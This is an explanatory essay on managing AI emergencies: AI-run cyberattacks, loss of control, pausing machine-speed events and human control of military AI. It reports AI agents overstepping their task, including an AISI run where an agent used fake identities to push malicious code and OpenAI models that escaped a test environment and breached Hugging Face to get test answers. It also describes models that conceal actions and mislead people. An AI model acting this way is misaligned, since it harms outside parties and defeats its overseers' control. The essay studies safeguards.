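The AI company Anthropic disclosed a cyberattack campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and believes to be sponsored by the Chinese state. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* reports that the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies and government agencies, and that an AI model ran most of the operation. This was espionage, and an attack meant to cause damage would be a much graver emergency. Anthropic could name a suspect, but a victim may find that harder. In tests described in RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, one AI model used the progress another model had already made against the same target. An investigator who later finds both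 sets of traces may not know which attacker did what.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a small loss of control in July 2026. It had set autonomous agents (AI systems that pursue a task through many actions without a person approving each one) to solve a cybersecurity challenge, given them internet access and switched off some of their safety filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents went beyond the task and acted against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

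This activity went on from 25 to 28 July before general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. AISI then stopped every run within an hour, which it could do because the agents were running on its own machines. It had records of what the agents had done but could not be sure when they had recognised that the targets were real, or how far they had treated the activity as a fictional test.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is an example of a dangerous discovery. When OpenAI unveiled the model on 3 September 2026, it said Astra was the first to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk in its safety framework. This meant that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without step-by-step human guidance. The Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi reported that the finding led OpenAI to delay public access. OpenAI also strengthened the model's safeguards. In tests designed to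 trick it into helping with forbidden cyber tasks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Astra had not yet harmed the public, so this was an AI emergency only in a loose sense. The urgency of such a discovery depends on how soon someone less careful has the same capability. In 2025 AISI found that models anyone can download lagged six to ten months behind the leading ones, and it later measured smaller gaps. These gaps leave time for the relevant people to meet, if the developer informs them.

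### Emergencies that start slowly

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, expects loss of control over AI to happen "gradually, and then suddenly", a phrase from Hemingway. IST's *An AI Loss of Control "Warning Shot"* (2026) is an interview with three researchers who have studied the warning signs. One of them, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, describes a model that first withholds information, then misleads people and then acts against their intentions, while appearing normal most of the time.

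The researchers propose five levels of severity, which policymakers could use to decide when to stop and intervene. At the third level, people can still reverse what is happening, even if several warning signs have appeared together. The fourth level begins when they may be losing that ability, because the system may be concealing its actions and working against safety measures, and it may already have done real harm. Such concealment also makes it harder to tell which level the system has reached. The researchers call their findings probabilistic and forward-looking.

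AISI's incident fits their description on a small scale. The agents were active for about three days, but the underlying mistake was older. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk when it was testing weaker models, and it admits it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved.

In a slow emergency, inattention is a bigger problem than lack of time. The photographs of Cuba taken on 14 October 1962 gave Kennedy a reason to summon ExCom, but a gradual loss of control over AI may have no such moment. The autumn of 1950 is a better comparison, because Truman's advisers had weeks to warn him about MacArthur's advance in Korea and none of them did.

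### Cimbala's test

Well before the current concern with AI, the political scientist Stephen Cimbala asked how cyberattacks and other information warfare would affect a nuclear crisis in *Nuclear Crisis Management and "Cyberwar"* (2011). He developed the argument in *Nuclear Crisis Management and Deterrence* (2018). Drawing on George and others, he reduced successful crisis management to four requirements and looked for a way cyberwar could disrupt each of them.

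Clear communication is the first requirement, both between the adversaries and within each government. If one side has planted a virus in the other's networks, the virus could alter or destroy messages during the crisis. A message meant to show resolve might then look like an offer to yield, and the side that received it would press on and meet unexpected resistance. Cyberattacks could also cut leaders off from their own commanders. This is especially dangerous if the leaders have authorised commanders to use nuclear weapons under certain conditions, because a commander who has lost contact may conclude that those conditions have been met. Cimbala's example is a Cold War missile submarine under attack, but the Soviet submarine B-59 came close to this in 1962 without any cyberattack.

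Leaders also need enough time to decide, because if they think time has run out, they may take a provocative step they would otherwise avoid. A government that sees false data spreading through its command system may fear that it will soon be unable to use its forces, and so rush to use them. Cimbala draws on the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair, who argued that a policy of launching on warning forces leaders to decide before repeated estimates can correct an early error.

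Cimbala's argument is loosest on his third requirement, the face-saving exit. He holds that a government under cyberattack will consider fewer alternatives and fall back on standard procedures because its staff cannot get good answers to their questions. This is plausible, but George's principle is about the options a government leaves its opponent, not its search for its own. Cimbala and Adam Lowther partly fill this gap in *Nuclear Crisis Management for the Information Age*, where they note that a cyberattack can have unforeseen knock-on effects, which make it hard to reverse course.

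Finally, each side needs an accurate picture of the other's intentions and capabilities. Cimbala illustrates this with the American U-2 that strayed into Soviet airspace on 27 October 1962. The case shows how easily governments misread each other in a crisis, but because nobody had tampered with any information that day, it doesn't show how much worse cyberwar would make the problem.

That weakness affects the whole argument. During the Cold War, no two states with both nuclear weapons and advanced cyber weapons faced each other in a crisis, so Cimbala had to reason from older cases. In 2011 he also acknowledged that cyberwar might sometimes help a stronger state prevail without mentioning its nuclear weapons. In *Nuclear-Crisis Management and Cyber War* (2022), he still wrote that the rule book for such crises "remains to be written". His four requirements also leave out limited objectives,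 and he treats political control mainly as keeping communications open.

Critics of a draft of the 2018 article also objected that leaders who want to end a crisis without war have little reason to start a cyberwar in the middle of it, and would more sensibly save it for a first strike. Cimbala accepted this logic but replied that a government might use cyberattacks to bargain, for instance by disrupting an opponent's missile launches to make him doubt his own forces. He could have put more weight on two other possibilities in his own work that do not require either leader to choose a cyberattack, and that autonomous agents make more plausible. Malware that one side planted earlier might activate unexpectedly or escape its makers' full control. A third party might also attack one of the rivals, either to provoke a war between them or for its own reasons.

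In an argument a little closer to AI, Cimbala and Lowther warn that technology that helps forces find and hit targets faster can also leave them with less understanding of what they are hitting and what will follow. They consider deception the most dangerous kind of cyberattack, worse than destruction, because leaders who distrust their information may be unwilling to wait.

Cimbala ends his case by citing Martin Libicki, who studied escalation in cyberspace for RAND. Libicki thought crisis management had time to work if a government was under little pressure to respond quickly, could tolerate a temporary loss, and had grounds for giving the other side the benefit of the doubt. He thought it was likely to fail if delay was harmful and there was no room to dispute what had happened, who had done it and why. Not knowing who attacked may therefore help a government in one respect, by giving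 it a reason to hold back, though officials might not use the uncertainty that way.

### The Robot Insurgency exercise

In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the agent carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. Hugging Face could tell that the intruder was an AI system but not which model was behind it. Fortune (2026) reported that most of the 17,600 actions in the attack achieved nothing on their own, but that together they opened a path into the network. They also left the defenders with a lot of evidence to interpret.

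On 21 July OpenAI announced that its own models had broken into Hugging Face. According to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, with their safety refusals reduced. They broke out of the test environment and went to Hugging Face because it stored the answers to the test. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, put the first escape attempt at around 9 July and the intrusion at 11 to 13 July, and reported that the attacker remained unidentified for about a week. Hugging Face had been investigating a cyberattack that happened because another company lost control of its models.

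Researchers at RAND had already put officials and analysts in a much worse version of this position. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which the researchers ran four times over two months from the spring of 2025. Each session lasted two hours and needed no preparation. The exercise was designed for 10 to 16 players, and each session had 11 to 14. They acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the American president, and a facilitator played the national security advisor.

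In the first turn, the players learned of a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country, and reports of similar attacks were coming in from around the world. Nobody could tell the players who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, investigators had traced the attack to uncontrolled AI agents, which were spreading through the world's computer systems and had begun to take over factories. The agents had no known motives and did not communicate.

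In the first turn, the players' advice depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted a forceful response, including moves to forestall China in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If it was a rogue AI agent, they thought the United States would need China's help immediately to lock down networks. A government cannot easily mobilise against China and seek its close cooperation at the same time.

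The players worried about further attacks, and said that not knowing whether more were coming would push them towards more aggressive and disruptive measures, whereas Libicki's argument might suggest that uncertainty would make them patient. But the players also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. These measures are the nearest thing in the exercise to Kennedy's blockade, since they are useful without committing the president to a view of who the enemy is.

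Once the players knew about the agents, they wanted to strike back but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. In every run they wanted to shut down vulnerable machines but doubted that the government could do it, partly because private companies build and operate them. One group pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks that officials needed to coordinate a response. In two runs, players disagreed about whether to encourage the public to destroy suspect machines. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by this stage and wished they had a plan prepared in advance.

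An exercise like this is good at showing which questions people ask when they are confused and where their answers conflict. The conflict over China is the most valuable result because the designers did not have to build it in. The importance of attribution is less of a discovery because the scenario withheld the attacker's identity and then asked the players how to respond.

The exercise cannot show how likely such an attack is or whether any of the responses would have worked. Nobody played the AI agents or the Chinese government, and the designers had written the second turn beforehand, so nothing the players did in the first turn could prevent it. The week between turns also meant that the players did not have to decide at machine speed. The players were not a close match for a real committee, since only 17 of the 50 across the four runs were current or former officials. The rest were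 analysts, and nine of the twelve players in the third run were junior analysts. Smith and colleagues changed the scenario slightly between runs, and they planned many more runs before drawing conclusions about the best policy.

### What current models can do

The agents in RAND's scenario could spread through well-defended systems all over the world. No public test has shown anything on that scale, but a recent one shows that AI models can now break into a single well-defended network without help. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced results from Zero Energy, the hardest of the institute's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing how well models can attack. Earlier ranges had contained a weak route for the models to find, but Zero Energy was built without deliberately including one.

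In *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), Zeljka Zorz describes a range that imitated a company doing sensitive research, with separate corporate, management and research systems, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and automatic protection on its computers. Each model started on a machine connected to the network, without a password for any of the company's systems. It had to take control of the research systems by recovering a scrambled form of the main administrator's password. AISI gave the models this goal and no further guidance. The models formed and tested theories about the defences, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

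GPT-6.2 Astra passed the UK's hardest cyber test in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra passed in all 11 that it completed, according to Ana Maria Constantin in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

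Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, as well as a Windows security feature that did not work well in the simulation. The software lacked recent security updates. The network was small, had no real users and did not use the cloud services that most organisations rely on. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. Most importantly for crisis management, no person or AI system was watching for the intrusion or responding to it.

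Fifteen hours is much longer than a missile's flight. A security team that noticed the attack early could do a lot in that time, but the test had no defenders, so it cannot show how much. An attacker could also run many copies of a model at once, so attacking hundreds of networks need not take much longer than attacking one. The low cost may matter as much as the speed. If breaking into a hardened network costs a few hundred dollars, far more people can afford to try it, which gives investigators more suspects, although most of these people would still need a model without working safeguards.

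Estimates of how fast AI is advancing soon go out of date. AISI measures progress in cyber capability by the length of the tasks that models can complete reliably, where length is the time a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, and newer models then beat that projection too.

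### Crisis management or chaos management?

Laird thinks that changes of this kind have made crisis management itself obsolete. He argues that it rested on five conditions: the normal state of affairs was stable, surprises fell within a known range, intelligence agencies could see threats developing, events took days or weeks, and people made the important decisions. In his view, AI is eroding all five, and governments must turn to "chaos management", which means acting in an environment whose basic features keep changing.

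Drawing on an OpenAI paper about international security, he gives three reasons. AI could compress decades of scientific progress into a few years, so a navy might not know whether its submarines will stay hidden for five years or fifty. A breakthrough could happen entirely inside a data centre, where satellites couldn't photograph it as they could a missile test. And capabilities could jump past a threshold, suddenly allowing one side to plan much further ahead than the other.

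His second reason is strong. OpenAI knew what Astra could do before outsiders did, and a less open developer could keep the discovery of a dangerous capability to itself for longer. But his submarine example concerns years of military planning. A government would have good reason to change what it buys because of it, but would learn little from it about what to do on the day of an emergency.

Laird also makes the Cold War look more orderly than it was. He describes the missile crisis as having "known actors, measurable capabilities, calculable escalation ladders". But the CIA badly underestimated the number of Soviet troops in Cuba, and ExCom did not know who had ordered the attack on the U-2 over the island. Given these gaps, Kennedy could not have practised crisis management either if it required Laird's five conditions.

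None of the four kinds of emergency removes all of these conditions. In a military clash at machine speed, the two governments can still talk to each other. A state that uses AI to carry out a cyberattack is harder to identify, but once it is identified, threats and offers can influence it. A loss of control may leave nobody to bargain with, but it can give months of warning. A dangerous discovery is hard for outsiders to detect, but it usually leaves time to act. The second turn of RAND's exercise comes closest to the chaos Laird describes, and even there the players' first thought was to cooperate with China, which is ordinary diplomacy.

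Some of Laird's remedies would also suit an old-fashioned crisis manager. He recommends backup systems and spare capacity, more openness between rivals to avoid accidental escalation, and international arrangements that governments can adapt quickly. He denies that he wants to replace structure with improvisation. He breaks with George mainly by proposing to spread authority downwards when events move too fast for central approval, and he accepts that this raises hard questions about risk and accountability. The missile crisis supports both sides, since local officers shot down the U-2 over Cuba but another kept B-59 from using its nuclear torpedo.

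## Can anyone create a pause when events move at machine speed?

In George's account, a pause gives the opponent time to assess the situation, receive proposals and decide. Kennedy created pauses in 1962 by spacing out the steps of the blockade. This method fails at machine speed, when automated systems drive events too fast for a person to judge each step. By the time a president has approved a pause, the machines may have taken thousands more actions, so another machine has to start the pause, following instructions that people gave it in advance.

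Stock and futures exchanges already pause trading automatically. Their record is the best evidence on such pauses, with the major caveat that an exchange, unlike anyone managing a crisis, can make all the participants stop.

### An illustration of what delay costs

Suppose that in a hypothetical emergency, harm doubles every T hours and leaders need D hours to decide what to do. While they decide, the harm grows by a factor of 2^(D/T). If it doubles every hour and the decision takes six hours, the factor is 2^6, or 64.

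| Harm doubles every | Decision takes 1 hour | Decision takes 6 hours | Decision takes 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2 | 64 | about 17 million |
| 6 hours | 1.1 | 2 | 16 |
| 24 hours | 1.03 | 1.2 | 2 |

How much the harm grows during deliberation depends only on the ratio of deliberation time (D) to doubling time (T). If the danger in Cuba had doubled daily, it would have grown by the same factor of 64 during ExCom's six days of deliberation. Half of the final harm arrives in the last doubling period, so when harm doubles hourly, leaders who decide one hour sooner cut it by half.

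Leaders can shrink D, mostly by making decisions in advance, or lengthen T with a pause. Even a partial pause helps. If it slowed the doubling from every hour to every six hours, the harm during a six-hour decision would grow by a factor of 2 instead of 64.

The formula exaggerates the effect of long delays. Attackers run out of targets and defenders respond, so nothing doubles 24 times in a day. The formula is most useful for comparing short delays early in an emergency.

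### Five seconds in the futures market

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of leading American shares, fell to about 9 per cent below the previous day's close and rebounded within minutes. A joint report by two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, traced the start of this "flash crash" to an automated trading program (CNNMoney, *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*, 2010).

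Part of the danger came from stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a chosen level. Each sale can push the price down to the next trader's level. *Excitability of High-Frequency Positive Feedback* (2026) gives a condition for such a cascade. Let Φ(d) be the total volume of selling that a price fall of d sets off, and let λ be the amount each unit of selling lowers the price, with prices measured in logarithms. Forced selling then lowers the price by λΦ(d). The market becomes fragile where λΦ′(d) is greater than 1, because a small further fall then triggers enough selling to cause a bigger one. If λΦ′(d) were instead a constant 0.5, an initial fall of 1 per cent would lead to another 0.5 per cent, then 0.25 and so on, for a total of about 2 per cent.

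The company CME Group runs the market in E-mini S&P 500 futures, contracts that follow the S&P 500 share index. Its software watched for this kind of cascade, in steps that CME Group's *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010) describes:

1. Before executing stop orders, the software checked whether they would carry the price outside a set range, which was 6 index points for this contract.
2. If they would, it put the market into a "reserve" state. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place.
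3. After a short interval, trading resumed with whatever orders had arrived in the meantime.

On 6 May the software paused trading for five seconds at 13:45:28 Chicago time. The futures price reached its low for the day at that moment and then began to climb. CME Group (2010) attributed the recovery to the pause, which had given traders a chance to supply the missing buy orders. In the formula, the halt lowered λ, because a sale moves the price less when more buyers are waiting. It did not change Φ, because other traders' stop orders stayed in place.

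CME had an interest in praising its own safeguard, and we can't tell from a single recovery what would have happened without the halt. But the timing of the recovery is striking, and FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that members of a committee advising the regulators also thought the halt had worked well. They added that a five-second halt might be too short after major news.

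Five seconds is too short for a person to assess, consult and decide in George's sense. Many of the orders that arrived in time probably came from other programs. People had done their thinking earlier, when they wrote those programs and chose CME's threshold.

The New York Stock Exchange also slowed trading in some individual shares that afternoon, with less success. It put Procter & Gamble into a reserve state of its own 24 seconds after the futures halt began. Brokers' systems sent their orders to other exchanges, which did not have to follow the New York rule and may have had fewer buyers. The share kept falling for another 83 seconds. Accenture, a consulting company, briefly traded at one cent. Euromoney's *FX comment* reported that the SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro, said the exchanges' differing rules had made the disruption worse, although the final joint report did not treat this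 as a dominant factor. In June the SEC approved a uniform rule that required every American stock exchange to stop trading a share for five minutes if its price moved 10 per cent within five minutes.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker responsible for about a tenth of trading in listed American shares, had no effective automatic stop on its order router when the router malfunctioned on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reports that a technician had installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, which still held a program Knight had stopped using in 2003. Customers' orders activated the old program. The program should have stopped once it had filled an order, but Knight had since moved the function that counted completed trades, so it kept going. It turned 212 customer orders into more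 than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight lost over $460 million, roughly $10 million a minute.

Senior staff at Knight noticed a large position building up as soon as the market opened. The account holding it had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block orders. Knight had an automatic shutdown only for certain strategies of one trading group. The main monitoring tool did not display the limits or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

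Technicians looked for the fault while the router was still trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old program on those servers too. The SEC found that the staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

Knight had people watching who could have disconnected the router. Instead, they spent the time diagnosing the fault, which was slow and led them to make a worse mistake. They could have stopped the orders without a diagnosis. If a rule had automatically stopped the router at the account's limit, the staff could have searched for the fault without losing more money.

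### China's circuit breakers

A badly designed halt can also speed up the events it is meant to slow. On 1 January 2016 China introduced a "circuit breaker" for its whole stock market. Trading stopped for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 index of large companies rose or fell by 5 per cent, and for the rest of the day if the move reached 7 per cent.

Both halts came into force on the first trading day, 4 January. Losses reached 7 per cent only seven minutes after the 15-minute break ended, with trading volumes at their highest of the day, according to Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016). On 7 January the market closed for the day after 14 minutes of actual trading, according to the World Economic Forum's *What just happened to China's stock markets?* (2016). The regulator suspended the system that evening. It thought the breaker had amplified the market's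 swings, according to *Weekly Review 1/2016* (2016) from BOFIT, a Bank of Finland research institute.

The Conversation's *China's stock market is in for a turbulent 2016* explains why the prospect of a trading halt can encourage selling. When the index is down 6 per cent, a shareholder who might want to sell later has a reason to sell at once, because trading stops at 7 per cent. When many shareholders reason this way, their sales bring on the halt they fear. Economists call this the magnet effect. Research on New York trading in October 1997 also found signs of it, though the evidence on market-wide halts is still limited.

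Investors had another reason to sell that week besides the breaker. A ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire, and some analysts expected them to sell more than a trillion yuan of shares, according to Monash Lens' *Just another bad day in the office for China's lonely stock traders* (2017). A spokesman for the regulator also denied that the breaker was the main cause of the slump, but admitted that "the negative effect of the mechanism outweighed its positive effect". His denial is weaker evidence than his admission because he had an interest in playing down the breaker's role.

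Analysts quoted in Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) thought China's two thresholds were too low and too close together. The American market-wide halts in force in 2010 had thresholds of 10, 20 and 30 per cent, and even the flash crash did not reach the lowest. In China, an ordinary bad morning could trigger the first halt, and when trading resumed, a further fall of only two percentage points would trigger the second.

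### Halting AI traders

AI agents now trade shares too. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) tested whether halts designed for other traders can stop them. They gave three large language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash) a holding of 300 shares and a fake headline announcing an investigation into the company. Luna sold in 77 per cent of cases, and the other two sold every time. Each sale covered all or nearly all of the shares.

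The researchers then simulated a market with up to 800 agents that traded as the models had. Each agent decided once every four minutes, the time a popular AI trading design took to reach a decision. With 200 DeepSeek agents, the fake headline led to a fall of at least 5 per cent in 92 per cent of runs, and the market crashed in every run with 300 or more agents.

Wang and Saxena next added the pause rule that American exchanges apply to shares in large companies. The rule keeps the price within 5 per cent of its average over the previous five minutes, and stops trading for five minutes if the price stays at the edge of that band for 15 seconds. In 300 runs with the fake headline and 200 or 400 agents, the pause never started. The agents' orders arrived over four minutes, so the average fell along with the price.

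A simpler rule inside the agents' own trading software did much better. It froze their new orders for ten minutes whenever the price fell unusually fast within one minute, without waiting for the language model. With 400 agents, it reduced the average worst fall after the headline from about 9.6 per cent to 1.1 per cent.

The researchers also tried two versions of a limit on losses. When each agent stopped trading after losing 3 per cent, the agents no longer deepened a crash that had started elsewhere. But when agents sold their shares at that point, as an ordinary stop order would, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks. The freeze on new orders could not prevent this because the forced sales bypassed it.

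A crash in this market is easier to recover from than a real emergency, because the market always contains traders who know what the share is worth and buy when it is cheap. The price recovers by itself once the agents stop selling. The agents also acted on the same four-minute cycle. When the researchers varied the interval between one and ten minutes, 400 DeepSeek agents crashed the market in only 13 per cent of runs. Still, the result for the exchange's pause suggests that an existing safeguard may not detect a new kind of trouble.

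### What a useful pause requires

These cases suggest that a useful pause triggers automatically, binds every relevant party, leaves essential services running and gives people something to decide.

The clearest lesson of Knight Capital is that halts should trigger automatically, and regulators already require this in part. European rules oblige algorithmic trading firms to have a kill function that can cancel all their unexecuted orders. But none of the 15 academic designs for AI trading that Wang and Saxena reviewed described a halt that worked without input from the language model. They also cite a survey in which 72 per cent of American banks lacked either a kill switch for their AI models or procedures for reporting failures. The trigger must also measure the right quantity, because a rule that compares the price with its recent average can miss a steady decline.

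The parties that matter for a pause are those whose actions drive the harm. On 6 May 2010 the New York exchange could slow its own trading but not trading at its competitors. The freeze in Wang and Saxena's simulation applied only to the AI agents, and it worked partly because the traders who were buying could continue. A pause that stopped both attackers and defenders would lose this advantage.

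Leaving essential services running makes a pause less harmful and less frightening. During CME's pause, traders could still see the market and change or cancel their orders. China's second halt closed the share, index futures and options markets together. Investors could not sell or protect themselves during the halt, so they rushed to act before it began.

People also need a question they can answer in the time available. At Knight, stopping the router would have left staff with a manageable question, whether it was safe to reconnect. China's 15-minute break gave investors time to think, but their most pressing question was how to sell before the next halt. A pause also leaves existing exposure unchanged. *Resolution-Aware Perpetual Futures on Binary Prediction Markets* (2026) makes this point about contracts tied to prediction markets, where people bet on future events: a halt can prevent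 late trades but does not change what happens to positions that remain open.

### Pauses in three AI emergencies

Suppose the automated defences of two navies start firing at each other. Each government can program its own weapons to hold fire after a certain number of shots, if it has not delegated that choice to commanders or to the machines. But no one has authority over both navies, as a financial exchange has over its traders. The governments would have to agree on a common rule beforehand, and each would have to believe that the other's weapons followed it. They would also want their early-warning systems, their missile defences and their line to each other to keep working during a pause.

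A known threshold for a pause could create a magnet effect in a military clash too, much as traders may rush to sell before a trading halt. A commander who expects a freeze after ten minutes has a reason to fire his most valuable shots in the first nine. The comparison may be too pessimistic, because a commander, unlike a trader, answers to a government that may want the clash to end.

If both sides did stop, a military clash would meet the last condition better than any other AI emergency. The two governments could ask each other whether anyone had intended the clash and what each wanted, which is how George meant a pause to be used. U Thant's 1962 appeal shows that a third party can propose a standstill that both leaders accept. His method suits the political dispute that follows a clash, but letters between leaders are too slow for the first minutes.

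The victim of a cyberattack can pause its own systems but not the attacker. Automatically disconnecting the affected machines stops an intruder who still needs the connection, but it does not recover stolen data or remove hidden access elsewhere. A hospital or power company cannot disconnect everything, so it has to decide in advance which systems must keep working and separate them from the rest.

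Defenders have more time in such an attack than "machine speed" suggests. If an attack were as slow as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run in AISI's test, defenders could take six hours to decide and still act in time, provided an alarm sounded at the start. An automatic trigger would therefore help mainly by detecting the attack. Once the intruder is isolated, people can make useful decisions, such as which machines to rebuild and whom to warn.

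Whether anyone can pause stray AI agents depends heavily on who controls the machines they run on. In its July 2026 incident, AISI could impose a pause on every agent because they all ran on its own computers. It lacked only a trigger that would have started the pause earlier.

If agents can copy themselves onto other people's computers, stopping only some of them gains little time. Suppose again that their number doubles every hour. Stopping 90 per cent leaves a tenth, which grows back to the original number in log₂(10) hours, or about 3.3. Stopping 99 per cent gives about 6.6 hours, just enough for the six-hour decision in the earlier illustration. Governments might then consider shutting down whole networks, along with all the services that depend on them.

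An agent spreading on its own may also not benefit from time to reconsider, in which case a pause would help only the people trying to stop it.

### Who gains from the time

A pause helps whichever side makes better use of it. Soviet crews kept working at the missile sites during the pause in 1962, and an adversary who keeps acting at machine speed gains an advantage more quickly. If only one navy's weapons hold fire, that navy may lose ships before its government has decided anything.

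A government or company has a much stronger case for stopping alone when its own system is doing the damage. Knight would have gained from stopping immediately, whatever other traders did. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, the investors who owned the AI agents lost 5.2 per cent of their holdings when 400 agents sold on the fake headline, so the freeze protected the people whose agents it stopped. To test the objection that a halt traps investors when the bad news is true, they also let the share's real value fall by 8 per cent. Without controls, 400 agents pushed the price 9.6 to 11.1 per cent below the new value, and their investors did worse than if they had kept their shares. With the freeze and the loss limits, the price settled within 0.1 per cent of the new value.

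An attacker may also want a pause to happen. If a company's network disconnects itself whenever it detects suspicious traffic, someone who can imitate that traffic can shut the company down without breaking in. Automatic selling has the same weakness, since someone who had bet against a share could profit when the AI agents react to a fake headline. Requiring two independent signs of trouble before a pause begins would make this harder but would also delay the pause in a real attack.

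### What a false alarm costs

A sensitive trigger causes some needless pauses. In hours without a shock, the freeze stopped 400 DeepSeek agents an average of 0.6 times an hour. It stopped 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times an hour, because their own trading moved the price more. Each freeze lasted ten minutes, so the Gemini agents could not have placed orders for about 24 minutes of every quiet hour. Raising the threshold from three times the normal price variation to five cut the needless freezes to 0.2 an hour for DeepSeek and 1.5 for Gemini. Together with the loss limits, the freeze still kept each price fall within 1.5 percentage points of the fall that occurred without any agents.

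An investor can tolerate a few missed trades, but a hospital cannot work if its records are unavailable for 24 minutes of every hour, and a warship whose defences pause that often is an easy target. To choose a sensible threshold for a military or cyber pause, planners would first need to find out how often a given trigger fires in normal conditions.

Frequent false alarms also teach people to ignore real ones. Knight's systems sent staff 97 automated emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and its staff did not usually read them. A trigger that works without human attention avoids this problem at first, but operators may switch the trigger off if it interrupts them too often.

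Pausing in two stages would reduce the harm from each mistake. The first stage could slow a system down or restrict what it may do, so it could have a low threshold, while a complete stop would require much stronger evidence. China's experience suggests keeping the two thresholds well apart, so that the first stage does not set off a rush to act before the second.

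## Can political leaders control military moves made with AI?

Leaders can use the time a pause gives them only if they still direct their own forces. When an AI system selects the evidence, proposes a military step or carries it out, a president can still authorise the step but lose much of what else George meant by presidential control.

### Approving, understanding and stopping

Officials often promise to keep a "human in the loop", meaning that a person must agree before a weapon fires. The phrase conflates three different abilities: approving an action, understanding it, and stopping it. A leader approves an action by giving the permission it needs. Understanding it means knowing what it will do, why a person or an AI system proposed it, and how it could go wrong. Stopping it requires a working way to call it off and enough time to do so.

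An officer can approve a military action without controlling it, as happened during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. After the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down an allied Tornado jet, the Army kept launchers on standby so that a person had to take a deliberate step before they could fire. An officer later ordered launchers to ready status, intending only to prepare. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group in Washington, this order automatically triggered an engagement, and the officer either did not know that it would or forgot under pressure. He had no time to stop it, and Patriot destroyed a second friendly aircraft.

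*Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), by Paul Scharre of the think tank Center for a New American Security, adds that the military then effectively took Patriot out of service for the rest of the invasion. The Army still had the capability, but in George's terms it was no longer a usable option.

A leader can approve a move without really choosing it even when no computer is involved. On 2 August 1964, North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the American destroyer *Maddox* in the Gulf of Tonkin. By one account, the navy duty officer who briefed President Johnson, a lieutenant commander, had drafted an order on his own initiative to send the ship back into the Gulf. Johnson asked what he recommended, read the draft and approved it at once. The admiral commanding the Seventh Fleet had already given the same order. Johnson probably wanted the ship to return, but the officer had framed the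 decision for him, and refusing would have meant reversing the admiral's order.

### How a recommendation narrows the choice

AI can put leaders in Johnson's position many times a day. It first narrows the information they receive. A system that sorts drone video and intercepted messages determines which few items people see, and CNAS warns that it might show analysts whatever confirms their existing beliefs about the enemy. A leader who asks for more evidence then gets more items selected in the same way.

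Ranking narrows the choice further. Suppose a system examines 10,000 vehicles and lists the 20 most likely to be missile launchers. Officers may debate those 20 carefully, but nobody looks at the other 9,980. The list also doesn't show which factors the ranking left out. It may reflect military value and the chance of a hit, but a president in a crisis also needs to know which strikes would look like the start of a general war.

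Finally, the system recommends an action, often with a deadline. An officer who rejects the recommendation has to explain why and answer for the consequences, but one who accepts it doesn't have to explain.

Approval gives people even less control when they approve recommendations in batches. Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras, professors at the US Army War College, call this bundling in their essay *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*. Suppose each recommendation has a 95 per cent chance of being right and errors are independent. A list of 50 then contains 2.5 errors on average, and a commander who signs the whole list has a 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92 per cent, chance of approving at least one mistake without knowing which item is wrong.

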